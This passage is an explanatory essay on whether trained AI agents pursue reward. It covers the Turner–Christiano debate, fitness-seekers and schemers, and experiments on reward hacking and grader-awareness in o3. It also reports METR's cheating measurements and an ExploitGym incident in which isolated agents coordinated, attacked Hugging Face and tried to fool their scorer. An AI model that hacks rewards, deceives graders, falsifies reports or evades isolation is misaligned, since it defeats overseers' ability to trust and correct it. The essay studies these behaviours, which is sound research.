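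The two of them picture planners that score plans differently. Suppose 50 mazes remain, each offering one raspberry or one blueberry, and taking a single blueberry would make the agent choose blueberries from then on. A planner that adds up predicted reward expects 5,000 if it takes the blueberry and 50 if it doesn't, so it takes it. A planner that counts raspberries expects 0 if it takes the blueberry and 50 if it doesn't, so it chooses the raspberry. Both planners have the same foresight, so a better model of the world does not determine which fruit the agent chooses.

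Some systems do choose by reward, because their designers built them to. A contributor to the online discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target* gives the example of best-of-n sampling, in which a program draws several answers from a language model and returns the one a reward model scores highest. The program as a whole optimises the reward model's score, whatever goals the language model may have.

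Another contributor argues that model-free training can also produce a network that tracks reward by itself. If the left of two levers gives a reward, a simple network with no inputs learns to pull it, and keeps pulling it if the reward moves to the right lever. A recurrent network, which has a memory and receives its past rewards as inputs, switches to the right lever after a few failures, perhaps five, without further training. The contributor concludes that a model-free algorithm has produced a system that optimises reward.

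This is a good reply to anyone who thinks model-free training rules out such systems. But the experiment does not separate wanting reward from wanting to pull the lever that delivers it, since the two never conflict. The contributor also notes that a one-line program could replace the network in this task. The program would repeat its last choice if recent rewards were high enough and otherwise switch, and few people would say that it wants reward.

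### Selection and pursuit

*Reward is not the optimization target* also criticises the inference from "training selects for reward" to "the trained agent pursues reward". Evolution selected for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly success in passing on genes, yet people do not go through life trying to maximise it. Turner concludes that the inference is not valid in general, though some trained agents may still pursue reward.

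He also gives a reason to expect goals other than reward. Suppose an agent earns a reward exactly when it reaches a goal square, and the goal square is the only red thing in the environment. Selecting for reward then selects equally for reaching the square and for reaching red things. The rewards don't favour an agent that pursues reward itself over one that pursues anything that always accompanies it.

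Christiano thinks the evolutionary example is weak evidence. The human brain does a great deal besides searching for behaviour that earns an internal reward, so people's goals may be poor evidence about reinforcement learning. He also thinks people have a fairly strong desire for healthy, successful grandchildren, and that further selection would strengthen it. The example still shows that training on a loss doesn't logically guarantee an agent that pursues it, but Christiano is arguing about what to expect, not what is guaranteed.

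### Christiano's case for taking the loss seriously

Christiano agrees that trained policies probably do not purely optimise anything, and that gradient descent, which trains a network in small steps, does not find the best policy. But he does not think this tells us much about which policy it finds instead. If model A has a lower loss than model B, he sees that as a strong reason to expect gradient descent to find A rather than B. Training might get stuck before reaching A, but anyone who predicts B needs a specific reason to think it will get stuck.

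For a system that understands the world well, "choose the actions that I expect to be rewarded" will tend to score higher than "try to do the task", because real rewards never match the task exactly. Suppose human raters reward the right answer on 98% of questions but reward a confident wrong answer on the other 2%. A system that is always right scores 0.98, while a system that predicts the raters perfectly and answers accordingly scores 1. Over a million questions, the two systems give different answers 20,000 times. Training doesn't need unusual exploration to find the extra reward, because a system that sometimes makes mistakes will give plenty of confident wrong answers by accident.

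In the same discussion, Lukas Finnveden contrasts the blueberry, a single large reward that an agent could stay away from, with small gaps between reward and task, which are much harder to avoid. He finds it plausible that an agent would keep the goal of doing the task if reward and task differed only when the agent seized control of the reward, but less plausible if there are always small differences that training can act on. Steven Byrnes answers that a small advantage in reward might not be decisive. For example, regularisation, which favours simpler networks, could cause training to produce a policy that gets slightly less reward.

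Christiano also challenges the premise that training can strengthen only what is already there. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, learned to take account of what words mean and not just which ones tend to occur together. This is hard to explain if gradient descent can't build a way of thinking that a network doesn't already have. Turner replies that training can build new computations when a good decision depends on them. A network that has to turn towards the exit of a maze must learn to tell exits from walls, but it needs to know nothing about the register that stores its reward. This reply works where the exit and the reward always go together. It is less convincing in the example with the raters, because the network does need to predict what they will reward.

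Turner accepts that a lower loss may be a good reason to expect A, but denies that it explains A mechanistically, because it leaves out the steps that lead to A. He also thinks the argument suits supervised learning better, because each training example supplies the right answer. In reinforcement learning, the updates depend on what the agent happened to do.

In a later exchange, Christiano gives two more reasons to ask whether bad behaviour would receive a high loss. First, if it would, training will tend to correct it, given enough time, so developers have to worry only about cases where training gets stuck or where the first failure is already a catastrophe. Second, if training has selected a policy for low loss across a broad range of environments, that is some reason to expect low loss in other environments too. This second reason extends the attainment premise beyond the training data.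 Its strength depends on how closely the new environments resemble the old ones, and the corner-running mouse shows that it can fail.

Christiano also argues that if thinking about how each update shapes a network is the better approach, it should help people predict what existing models do. His own rule for GPT-3 was to ask which next word would be the best guess on the training data, given the model's knowledge and reasoning ability. He says that the rule works pretty well, and that many of its apparent errors disappear on a closer look at the training data. This is a modest form of the optimal-agent assumption, in which the model does as well as its abilities allow. The rule is much better at predicting text similar to the training data than at predicting an agent's choices in a situation unlike any in training.

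Christiano's research does not depend on the assumption that training on a loss produces an agent that pursues it. He wants training methods for which nobody can tell a plausible story that ends in deliberate harm, so he has to account for any system that training might plausibly produce, including one that reasons about how to get a low loss. He thinks it equally plausible that training would produce a system that cannot be described as pursuing goals at all, so he cannot rely on the system either to pursue a low loss or to ignore it.

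### Many motivations can earn the same reward

Even if Christiano is right that training finds policies with a very low loss, we may not be able to tell from the loss why those policies behave as they do. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a case much like the corner-running mouse, in which an agent learned to run to the right because the coin it was rewarded for was always there.

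This is a problem of identifiability, meaning that the data cannot determine which of several explanations is correct. If two motivations lead to the same actions in every training situation, they earn the same reward, and more data of the same kind cannot distinguish them. If developers put the coin in other places, the agent that runs to the right will score badly, but many other motivations will still fit the data.

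Varied training favors agents that seek reward over agents that try to do the task, because the latter earn less wherever the reward departs from the task. Developers can use rewards to train out a habit of running to the right, but not accurate and competent reward-seeking, which already earns all the available reward. This does not show that reward-seekers are common, since an agent with a separate habit for each kind of situation could also earn all of it.

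### The behavioural selection model

In December 2025 Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioural selection model, a way to reason about AIs when training cannot distinguish between their possible motivations. It treats an AI as a collection of cognitive patterns, which are computations that influence what the AI does. Mallen and Shlegeris call a pattern fit to the extent that the actions it causes in training bring about its own influence in deployment, and they use the model to identify the fittest patterns.

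They draw the consequences of an action as a causal graph. For the office robot, a simplified version would be:

robot picks up rubbish → photo looks clean → software records a low loss → training strengthens the pattern → pattern influences the deployed robot → pattern gains long-term power

A pattern could aim at any point in this chain, and three families of motivation come out as maximally fit:

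- **Fitness-seekers** aim for influence in deployment for its own sake, or for something that leads directly to it, such as reward.
- **Schemers** aim for something that influence would bring, such as long-term power, and try to get selected as a means to it.
- **Kludges** are mixtures of aims from earlier in the chain, such as a clean-looking photo, that together happen to produce the fittest behaviour.

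If there is only one best way to behave in training, all three behave that way and would exploit a flaw in the reward whenever doing so scored higher. Mallen argues that the difference still matters because they would generalise differently. In a new environment, a competent reward-seeker would look for new ways to get reward, including ones nobody had imagined. A kludge of habits is unlikely to pursue a strategy so far from anything in its training.

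The intended motivation is not on the list, because a system motivated only to do its task will pass up some rewards. Developers can help such a system earn more of the reward through inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training to exploit the reward, so that doing so follows instructions. A model with good motives can then also come close to the maximum reward.

Using the model to predict which motivation is most likely requires what Mallen calls implicit priors, which are much the same as the inductive bias missing from the counting arguments. *Fitness-Seekers*, which Mallen published in January 2026 at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, suggests two. One is that a single goal that applies everywhere may have an advantage, because training strengthens it on every task. If an agent trains on ten kinds of task for 1,000 updates each, a habit that helps with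 one kind receives 1,000 updates, while a general habit of working out what earns reward could receive 10,000. Turner mentioned this possibility in 2022, but noted that varied training selects just as strongly for agents that simply do the rewarded activities.

The other prior counts against schemers. A schemer must work out that getting selected serves its long-term goal, and be ready to stop seeking selection if that changes. Since the agent never uses that readiness in training, the reasoning might gradually disappear, leaving an agent that seeks selection for its own sake. Both considerations are plausible, but neither has been measured, so they give only a rough ordering.

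### Reward is not the only thing a fit agent could seek

Mallen (2026) argues that anyone who takes reward-seekers seriously should take other fitness-seekers seriously too. One kind of fitness-seeker wants a high reward for the current episode, the set of actions that share a reward. Another cares only about the return on its current action, the quantity Gₜ in the update rule. The two behave identically if the only reward comes at the end of an episode and there is no discounting, since every action then has the same return. They can differ if separate steps receive separate rewards. The second kind might be safer, because taking over the world in a single action is nearly impossible, but Mallen has little confidence that such an agent would fail to cooperate with itself across many actions.

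A deployment influence-seeker aims to be the system that does the work in deployment, and will give up reward if necessary. It can be fitter than a reward-seeker, because higher reward does not always mean stronger selection. PPO limits how far one update can change the probability of an action, usually to around 20%. Suppose a reward of 1 already reaches this limit, and an agent can choose between a certain reward of 1 and a 10% chance of 20. The gamble has a higher average reward, 2, but leads to a full-strength update only one time in ten, so an agent that aims to be selected takes the certain reward. Mallen notes that training might instead produce an agent that seeks reward but is indifferent to very large amounts of it.

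These differences affect whether developers can detect the problem. In what Mallen calls an honest test, developers truthfully offer an AI control over its own training in an isolated setting and watch whether it gives itself the maximum reward. The office robot might respond in the following ways:

| What the robot wants | In training | It can lower its recorded loss unnoticed | It can lower its recorded loss, but developers will then retire it |
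|---|---|---|---|
| A clean room | Cleans | Cleans | Cleans |
| A low recorded loss now | Cleans | Changes the record | Changes the record |
| To stay in use | Cleans | Changes the record if that helps it stay in use | Cleans |
| Long-term power | Cleans | Changes the record if that helps it gain power | Cleans |

The last column describes an honest test that the robot believes. The test exposes the robot that wants a low loss now, which is one reason Mallen thinks developers would probably notice that a simple reward-seeker was misaligned. But if they reject every robot that changes the record and train again, they may end up with a robot that wants to stay in use or one that wants long-term power, and both would pass the test. Training directly against the test could also teach a reward-seeker not to believe the offer.

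### What the model leaves out

Mallen presents these motivations as idealised extremes and expects real systems to have mixtures of them. In Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, he attributes much of the risk to systems that are only partly fitness-seeking and otherwise harmless. Even a small amount of another motivation can matter a great deal. For example, a reward-seeker with a slight interest in long-term power might sabotage a future system if it could do so without losing any reward now.

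He also says that the model omits the effect of an AI's own reflection, which might be the main cause of its motivations. An agent that wants reward for its current episode has little reason to preserve that aim, but even a weak long-term goal gives it a reason to preserve that goal. "Reward" may also stop making sense to an agent that could control the whole reward process. Changes like these could spread between copies of a system through shared memory, much as culture spreads between people. The system's motivations at the start of deployment may therefore be a poor guide to its later ones, and selection during training can't explain changes that happen after training ends.

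Like the four-step argument, the behavioural selection model starts from what training favours and assumes that the trained system does nearly as well as possible by that standard. Here the standard is the influence a pattern gains through its behaviour, rather than the loss. The model also drops the premise that all systems meeting the standard behave alike. It predicts similar behaviour only in training, so forecasting behaviour in deployment also requires evidence about which motivation the system has.

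The attainment premise remains, and Mallen puts conditions on it. He expects nearly maximal fitness mainly where selection is strong and no obstacle keeps training from discovering the fitter motivations. An agent that never tries the blueberry has met such an obstacle, so Mallen's model doesn't refute Turner's argument about exploration. The model applies to the many smaller rewards that an agent comes across in its ordinary work.

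## What trained models do with the reward they were trained on

Experiments can partly settle the disagreement between Turner and Christiano. Researchers can train a system on a known reward, change its surroundings or its beliefs about the reward, and watch what it does.

### Agents that ran past the coin

The agent mentioned earlier that learned to run to the right was playing a video game called CoinRun. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave their agents 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. When they moved the coin from its usual place to random places, the agents still dodged enemies and obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. In a rerun reported in *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.5%. The gap could just reflect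 the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

In another game, agents earned a reward for each chest they opened, and each chest needed a key. Keys were scarce in training. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agents routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, which only delayed their reward.

These agents scored well in training, so the attainment premise held, but the premise that all policies with a good score behave alike failed. The CoinRun failure was easy to fix once somebody noticed it. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem, and *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins spread over the last fifth of the level could then find them anywhere.

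The agents learned from pixels, and their training included no text about reward or training. Their behaviour is therefore weak evidence about language models, which have learned what a reward is from text before their reinforcement learning starts.

### When cheating changes more than the score

In November 2025, Anthropic researchers published a study of models that learned to hack their rewards in production training environments. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic writes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that the hacking led to "egregious misalignment", which went well beyond the cheating itself. Telling the model that hacking was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting, weakened the effect.

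*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports the same pattern in a separate experiment. Misalignment rose when models began to hack their reward, but not in runs that never learned to hack. Models that learned to hack under a prompt presenting it as good behaviour had misalignment scores very similar to those of models that never hacked. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes a version in which models learned from written examples of reward hacking. Models trained with an inoculating prompt still hacked in low-stakes cases but were much less likely to do so on unfamiliar programming tasks.

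The same hacks earn reward with or without the prompt, so the reward alone cannot explain the difference in later behaviour. One explanation is that a model that cheats against its instructions becomes more like a cheat in general, while a model that cheats with permission is still doing as it was told. This explanation doesn't require either model to care about reward.

*Shallow Beliefs* also tests whether a model can be taught to believe the permission. The experimenters trained a model on invented documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model then expressed this belief much more often, even in debates and under hostile questioning, but the belief did not prevent the misalignment. A model's stated view of reward hacking is therefore a poor predictor of how hacking will change it.

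### What models write about their graders

A language model can also reason about its grader, the automated process that scores its output. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, which OpenAI published in March 2026, Schoen and Nitishinskaya measured how often o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025, did this during part of its training. They read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, from a stage when it had received reinforcement learning to improve its capabilities but no safety training.

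"Metagaming" here means reasoning about scoring or oversight that isn't part of the scenario the model has been given. It became more common over training in tests of both capability and alignment. One narrow kind, remarking that a scenario looked like an alignment test, rose from 2% to 20.6% of samples in the alignment tests. Longer reasoning does not explain the trend, because metagaming also rose in a test where the reasoning stayed about the same length.

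The model thought more about the grader during training, but the rate of observed successful reward hacking stayed very low. In a test where the model could give a safety board false answers, the share of misaligned actions ended close to where it started.

Later training had mixed effects. In one test that pushes a model to falsify safety logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7%, and misaligned actions from 95.2% to 0.7%, by the time OpenAI deployed o3. In another, where a high score leads to unwelcome consequences for the model, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misaligned actions from 1.7% to 10.8%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the first result meant that o3 had learned to act well for good reasons or had learned not to write its reasoning down. A contributor to the discussion of *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* considers this the biggest open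 question about o3.

Even a model's explicit mention of reward is hard to interpret. Turner points out that "to get higher reward, I should do X" could loosely mean doing well, or could imitate how AI systems talk in the training text. The model could also want reward as a means to something else, or value it for its own sake.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) change a model's beliefs about the grader and measure whether its behaviour changes too, rather than relying on what the model writes.

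In a typical comparison, they trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in the programming language Python, and users prefer explicit loops. The other copy's documents have the preferences the other way round. Both copies then wrote programs, and the researchers calculated

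gap = (share with comprehensions in copy 1) − (share with comprehensions in copy 2)

The gap is positive if the model follows the grader's preference, negative if it follows the users' preference, and about zero if it ignores both. The documents have to describe two conflicting preferences because a model that learns only the grader's preference may infer that users share it. In early trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required comprehensions, inferred that the leadership agreed, and started using them.

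Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints of o3 (copies saved at different points in training), again without safety training. They used three features of coding style and 14 tests, and also set the grader against OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew over training, while the gaps between the other parties changed much less. The growth was clear on short programming problems but mixed on some longer tasks.

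The next experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. In this test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needs to finish its task. The early checkpoint broke its promise 40% of the time if the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leadership wanted honesty, and 24% of the time if they said the reverse. For the late checkpoint, the figures were 87% and 9%. Its rate before reading any documents was already close to 87%, so most of the difference came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty. A second test, on falsifying reports, gave a similar result.

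This is the best evidence so far that reinforcement learning can make a language model more reward-seeking. A fixed habit of breaking promises would not depend so heavily on the documents' description of the grader. But the experiment does not show whether the model seeks the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to another goal.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models to please a known party. The method mostly identified the right one, although the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. The invented documents might also favour one party in a way nobody noticed. *Shallow Beliefs* suggests that beliefs learned from such documents do not always affect behaviour as genuine beliefs would, so the method could miss some reward-seeking.

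The method also gave different results for two models that Redwood Research had trained to hack rewards. The training raised the average gap in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 percentage points for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. Højmark and colleagues note that the Kimi model had also learned to hack less thoroughly. They expect models with sophisticated and varied hacks are more likely to be reward-seekers, but a model can also hack through a narrow habit, such as always skipping difficult tests.

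### How reward-seeking could spread

A toy model can show when training would favour reasoning about the grader over habits that work for one kind of task. Suppose a model reasons about the grader in a share p of its attempts. These attempts earn r on average and the others earn s, so the average reward is

pr + (1 − p)s

Policy-gradient training changes the log-odds of p by an average of α p(1 − p)(r − s) per attempt, as in the raspberry and blueberry example. If p starts at one in a thousand, it grows very slowly, while the other 999 attempts in a thousand train habits specific to the task, which raise s. By the time p has grown much, s may have caught up with r, in which case training no longer reinforces reasoning about the grader.

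The result can change if the model trains on many kinds of task. With 1,000 kinds, reasoning about the grader occurs about as often across all of them as a specific habit occurs in one. If what the model learns about graders carries over from task to task and the specific habits do not, the two improve at similar rates, and reasoning about the grader can spread before its advantage disappears. If p starts at one in 10,000, this takes about 10,000 kinds.

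The toy model gives a reason to expect more reward-seeking as training becomes more varied, but only if reasoning about the grader earns more reward. A model that predicts its grader badly gains nothing by trying. The result also holds for any skill that is useful everywhere, such as arithmetic. Researchers would need to measure r, s and the amount of transfer in real training runs before using the toy model to make predictions.

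### A score that depends on how one treats cheating

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found extensive reward hacking when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June (METR, 2026). It was trying to measure the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that METR had tested with the same standard software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

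| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest. METR regards none of the estimates as robust, and it judged from other evidence that the model was not far more capable than its competitors. Someone who assumed only that the model would score highly would have been largely right, but would have learned little about whether it could do the work.

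The measurement does not show why the model cheated. METR points out that a task's wording and the prompts around it can also affect how often a model cheats.

### Agents that investigated their scorer

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack.

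Many of the agents had accidentally received tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. Within hours, they found a way to produce the data that counts as proof of success. But they believed the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject any proof they had obtained improperly, so they put much of their joint effort into fooling or tampering with this supposed check. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack on Hugging Face seemed mainly intended to find out how the scorer worked, not to steal answers.

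As far as Wijk and colleagues know, the check did not exist, and the agents could have passed with the proof they already had. The fully informed maximiser in the catastrophe theorem would have submitted that proof and had no need to attack anybody. Predicting what these agents did would have required knowing what they believed about the scorer.

Some agents also ran experiments that risked failing their own task to get information for the others. An agent that cares only about its own score would be unlikely to do this unless it had already lost its chance at a good score. Some may have been in that position, because agents recruiting volunteers often looked for others with little budget left. In one message, a recruiter argued that the recipient could no longer get a valid score anyway. Wijk and colleagues also attribute participation in the attack partly to a general inclination to help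 other agents.

Wijk and colleagues delegated much of the reading in their investigation to AI agents that were often unreliable, and the agreed scope did not include how the behaviour arose in training.

### Unintended solutions and valuing reward

When language models began to hack their rewards, people asked Turner whether this refuted his claim that reward is not the optimisation target. He answers that "reward hacking" covers both specification gaming, in which a system finds an unintended solution that scores well, and reward optimisation, in which it pursues the reward signal for its own sake. His claim was about reward optimisation, and he says almost all the behaviour observed so far is specification gaming.

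To separate the two, researchers need situations in which a system can have a higher reward or a completed task, but not both. Turner has said what would count against his prediction:

- The system chooses the reward over the completed task more than 70% of the time and in varied contexts.
- It tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by tampering with the reward function or deceiving the process that assigns the reward.
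- The behaviour comes from ordinary reinforcement learning, without instructions or demonstrations that teach the system to maximise reward.

To rule out the imitation of stories about AI, Turner suggests repeating any such result with a model that has never read about AI.

The evidence from o3 meets part of this standard. In the honesty test, the late checkpoint usually left its task unfinished if it believed the grader preferred honesty. In another example, a user asked for an odd number, stray text in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4. Højmark and colleagues chose that transcript as an illustration, so it is not evidence of how often this happens. The model did not try to change the reward signal in either case.

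The ExploitGym agents tried to deceive the process that scored them. However, agents with impossible tasks did not have the option of completing the task without reward, so their behaviour doesn't show whether they would have preferred that to getting the reward. The incident also occurred in a single evaluation, and nobody has shown that ordinary training alone produced the behaviour.

Turner's distinction helps test his theory but is less useful as a measure of danger. A model that deceives its supervisor whenever it believes a grader will approve is unsafe whether or not it cares about the reward number stored in memory. The distinction matters more for predicting what such a model would do if it gained control of the grader, because a reward optimiser would then have a reason to set its own score.

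### Rewards that models leave uncollected

Models often pass up rewards that a maximiser would take. Turner cites an experiment in which Anthropic researchers gradually led a Claude model towards modifying its own reward function. By his count, it did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

*Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a sceptical online essay, says it is nearly impossible to get Anthropic's Opus models to act on facts that should change their behaviour if they were trying to satisfy the user, or even to convince a careless judge that the user was satisfied. The essay likens their behaviour to obeying an overpowering urge. In a reply, one of Højmark's co-authors cites their experiment as evidence that models do adapt to what they think the grader wants, most clearly OpenAI's models. Both views could be right if different training methods have produced different motivations.

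Explicit reasoning about graders also seems rare in ordinary use. In samples of recent traffic, OpenAI confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of internal conversations with its coding agent and about 0.03% of ChatGPT's replies. These figures underestimate how much models take graders into account, because a model can do so without writing it down. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report in which a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

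Assuming that a model maximises reward is a good way to look for flaws in an automated test, especially one that is hard to pass honestly. But the assumption predicts the general behaviour of current models poorly, because models trained on the same reward can generalise very differently and many ignore rewards within their reach. It might fit future models better if reward-seeking keeps growing with more reinforcement learning, as it did in o3. However, that trend comes from four checkpoints of one training run, all saved before safety training, and it is not yet clear how much of the tendency remains in released models.

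## Worst-case reasoning as a research method

Nobody can yet predict how a particular model will generalise from its training. Paul Christiano responds by looking for a training method that would be safe in every plausible case, so that developers would not need to know which case they were in.

Cryptographers reason in a similar way. The inventors of public-key cryptography asked whether two people could communicate privately even if an eavesdropper read every message they sent. Most messages have no such eavesdropper, but a method that works against someone who reads everything also works against someone who reads only a little. If no method had worked, the inventors would have learned that private communication requires keeping eavesdroppers off the line. Buck Shlegeris uses this example in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021) to show that a pessimistic assumption can be useful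 to people who don't believe it.

### Searching for a failure story

In *My research methodology* (2021), Christiano calls an AI egregiously misaligned if it strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. He wants a training algorithm for which nobody can tell a plausible story that ends in such an AI. The algorithm must also be competitive, meaning that it costs little more than the unsafe method it would replace and works about as well. His procedure is roughly this:

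1. Propose an algorithm.
2. Look for a failure story, a concrete sequence of events, consistent with everything he knows, in which the algorithm produces an egregiously misaligned or uncompetitive system.
3. If the story survives the addition of more detail, repair the algorithm or replace it.
4. If no repair comes to mind, examine the story again. It may contradict itself, or it may depend on something he is willing to rule out, in which case he states the assumption that excludes it.
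5. Repeat.

One such assumption, which he calls strategy stealing, is roughly that people with aligned AI can copy whatever strategies an unaligned AI would use to gain influence.

The search could end with a precise algorithm that has no known failure story, which Christiano would then implement and test. It could also end with a general story about why every algorithm fails. He would count that as a success too, because it would show what makes the problem hard.

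### From human feedback to imitative generalisation

Christiano starts with an AI that sees the world through cameras and chooses actions. One network learns to predict what the cameras will show if the AI follows a given plan. People rate the predicted videos, another network learns to predict their ratings, and the AI searches for plans with high predicted ratings.

In the failure story, the predictive network has a more accurate model of the world than the raters do. Some plans would gain influence in ways the network can predict but nobody watching a video would notice. The AI could use this influence to take over the cameras and show a fictional scene that looks better than any real future. The search selects for whatever will look best, so it picks one of these plans.

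Christiano checks the story by filling in details. For example, the AI might be designing a computing cluster. It chooses configuration files with security holes that people can't recognise, and sends an innocent-looking email that enlists an outside attacker, who then corrupts the benchmarks that measure the cluster's performance. Christiano thinks this kind of reward hacking is pretty likely to happen eventually, but far from certain. He still rejects the algorithm, because the story is consistent with everything he knows about the world.

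A natural fix is to give the raters AI assistants that point out consequences the raters have missed. In iterated amplification, developers train the assistants on tasks that can be split repeatedly until the parts are small enough for people to judge directly.

This repair fails if important knowledge can't be divided into smaller parts. Suppose gradient descent searches through many possible models of physics and finds one that also predicts events off screen, such as what code a computer is running. The search is far more complex than anything the AI can do while it answers a question, so developers can't divide it among assistants. Developers who refuse to use the resulting model fall behind their competitors, but if they use it, they face the original problem again, because the chosen plan may involve off-screen computers that eventually hack the cameras, and the assistants can't warn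 them.

Imitative generalisation is meant to solve this by changing what the search looks for. It looks for a model of the world that people can understand, perhaps with help, and that lets them predict the data. In simplified form, it picks the model m with the highest

log₂ P(m) + log₂ P(data | m)

where P(m) is how plausible people find m before they see the data. People who understood the model could then work out for themselves whether somebody was hacking the cameras.

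In Christiano's next story, the best model describes the world atom by atom, and the video data is easy to read off the simulated atoms of the computer that stores it. People would also need to know which atoms make up a camera or a person. But if this information takes, say, 1,000 bits to state and does not improve the predictions, including it lowers the score by 1,000, so the search leaves it out.

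Christiano found this story inconsistent because the computer running the simulation is part of the world, so it would have to simulate itself in full detail, which is impossible. He then revised the story so that the AI uses shortcuts for some of the world, as any AI must. Its concepts could still be lower-level than ours, or simpler but alien, and still nothing would make the search include a translation. He decided that this version could probably happen, and went back to improving or replacing the algorithm.

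### Why theory might move faster than experiment

In 2021 Christiano put the chance of finding an algorithm with no plausible failure story at 25–50%. He expected theory to progress faster than experiment because it is often easier to think of one way an algorithm could fail than to find out how it behaves in practice. He could also work with toy cases, since an algorithm that works in the worst case has to work in those too, and he didn't need to know what future AI would look like or how soon it would arrive.

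This speed applies mainly to rejecting algorithms. One good failure story is enough to reject an algorithm, but if people can't find one, it may only be that nobody has thought of it yet. Christiano hopes for convincing arguments that an algorithm is safe, along with some years in which people look for a failure story and can't find one, but he does not expect a proof.

He also expects there to be far more applied work than theory eventually, even if the theory succeeds. A theoretical argument might show that a safe method costs only a bounded amount more than the unsafe one, but developers would need experiments to learn whether it costs 1.01 times as much or 101 times. He thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and only empirical work would matter, so he wanted people to do theoretical and empirical work at the same time.

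### Getting a model to report what it knows

The fullest published example of the method comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research organisation. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe a game between a builder, who proposes a training strategy, and a breaker, who looks for a case where it fails. They focus on the worst case because they fear that a strategy that works for human-level AI could break down soon afterwards, leaving too little time to develop another.

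Their AI guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. As in the earlier example, a network called the predictor forecasts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the AI carries out a sequence that leads to a good-looking video. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might replace the diamond with a fake, and the predictor would have to account for the swap to forecast the video correctly. The developers would like to ask the predictor whether the diamond is still there.

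The builder first proposes adding a reporter, an extra part of the network that answers questions using the predictor's internal calculations. The developers train the reporter on easy cases, where people can be confident of the answer, and hope it will also answer honestly in hard ones.

The breaker supposes that the predictor and the human raters both use Bayes nets, which are networks of variables linked by probabilities, to make inferences, but that their variables differ. The predictor might record what is at every point in the room, while a person thinks about "the diamond" and "the robber". Training could then produce either of two reporters. The direct translator converts the predictor's variables into human concepts and uses them to answer. The human simulator computes what a person would conclude from the video.

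| Situation | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe, in plain view | Yes | Yes |
| A robber visibly takes it | No | No |
| A robber swaps it for a perfect fake | No | Yes |

Only the first two situations occur in training, so the honest reporter and the human simulator have the same loss. If the raters ever mislabel a case, the human simulator copies the mistake and gets a lower loss than the honest reporter.

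The builder might respond by penalising complexity, since the human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think, whereas the direct translator only has to map the predictor's concepts to ours. But the further the predictor's concepts are from ours, the more complex that mapping becomes. Suppose the human simulator takes ten million parameters regardless of the predictor. A translator for a small predictor might take one million, and the penalty would favour it. If the predictor describes the room in terms of atoms, the translator might take 100 million, and the penalty would favour the human simulator.

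Christiano and colleagues find a counterexample to each of several more proposals, though they consider some of the counterexamples weak. In 2021 Christiano gave a 50% chance that the problem is solvable in the worst case and a 25% chance of major progress within a year.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) then held a public competition, which received 197 proposals in the main round and awarded 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, worth $274,000 in total. ARC's *ELK prize results* discusses the idea of rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick a story consistent with the video. It answers as if that story were true, so its answers vary without being honest.

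### Unrealistic models and undefined plausibility

Many people doubt that such examples are useful, because real neural networks do not simulate every atom or reason with one tidy Bayes net. Christiano replies that powerful models' thinking will be messy but will include steps like those in his examples. He has not seen an alignment technique that works because a model is complicated, so he doubts that a technique that fails on simple reasoning would succeed on complex reasoning.

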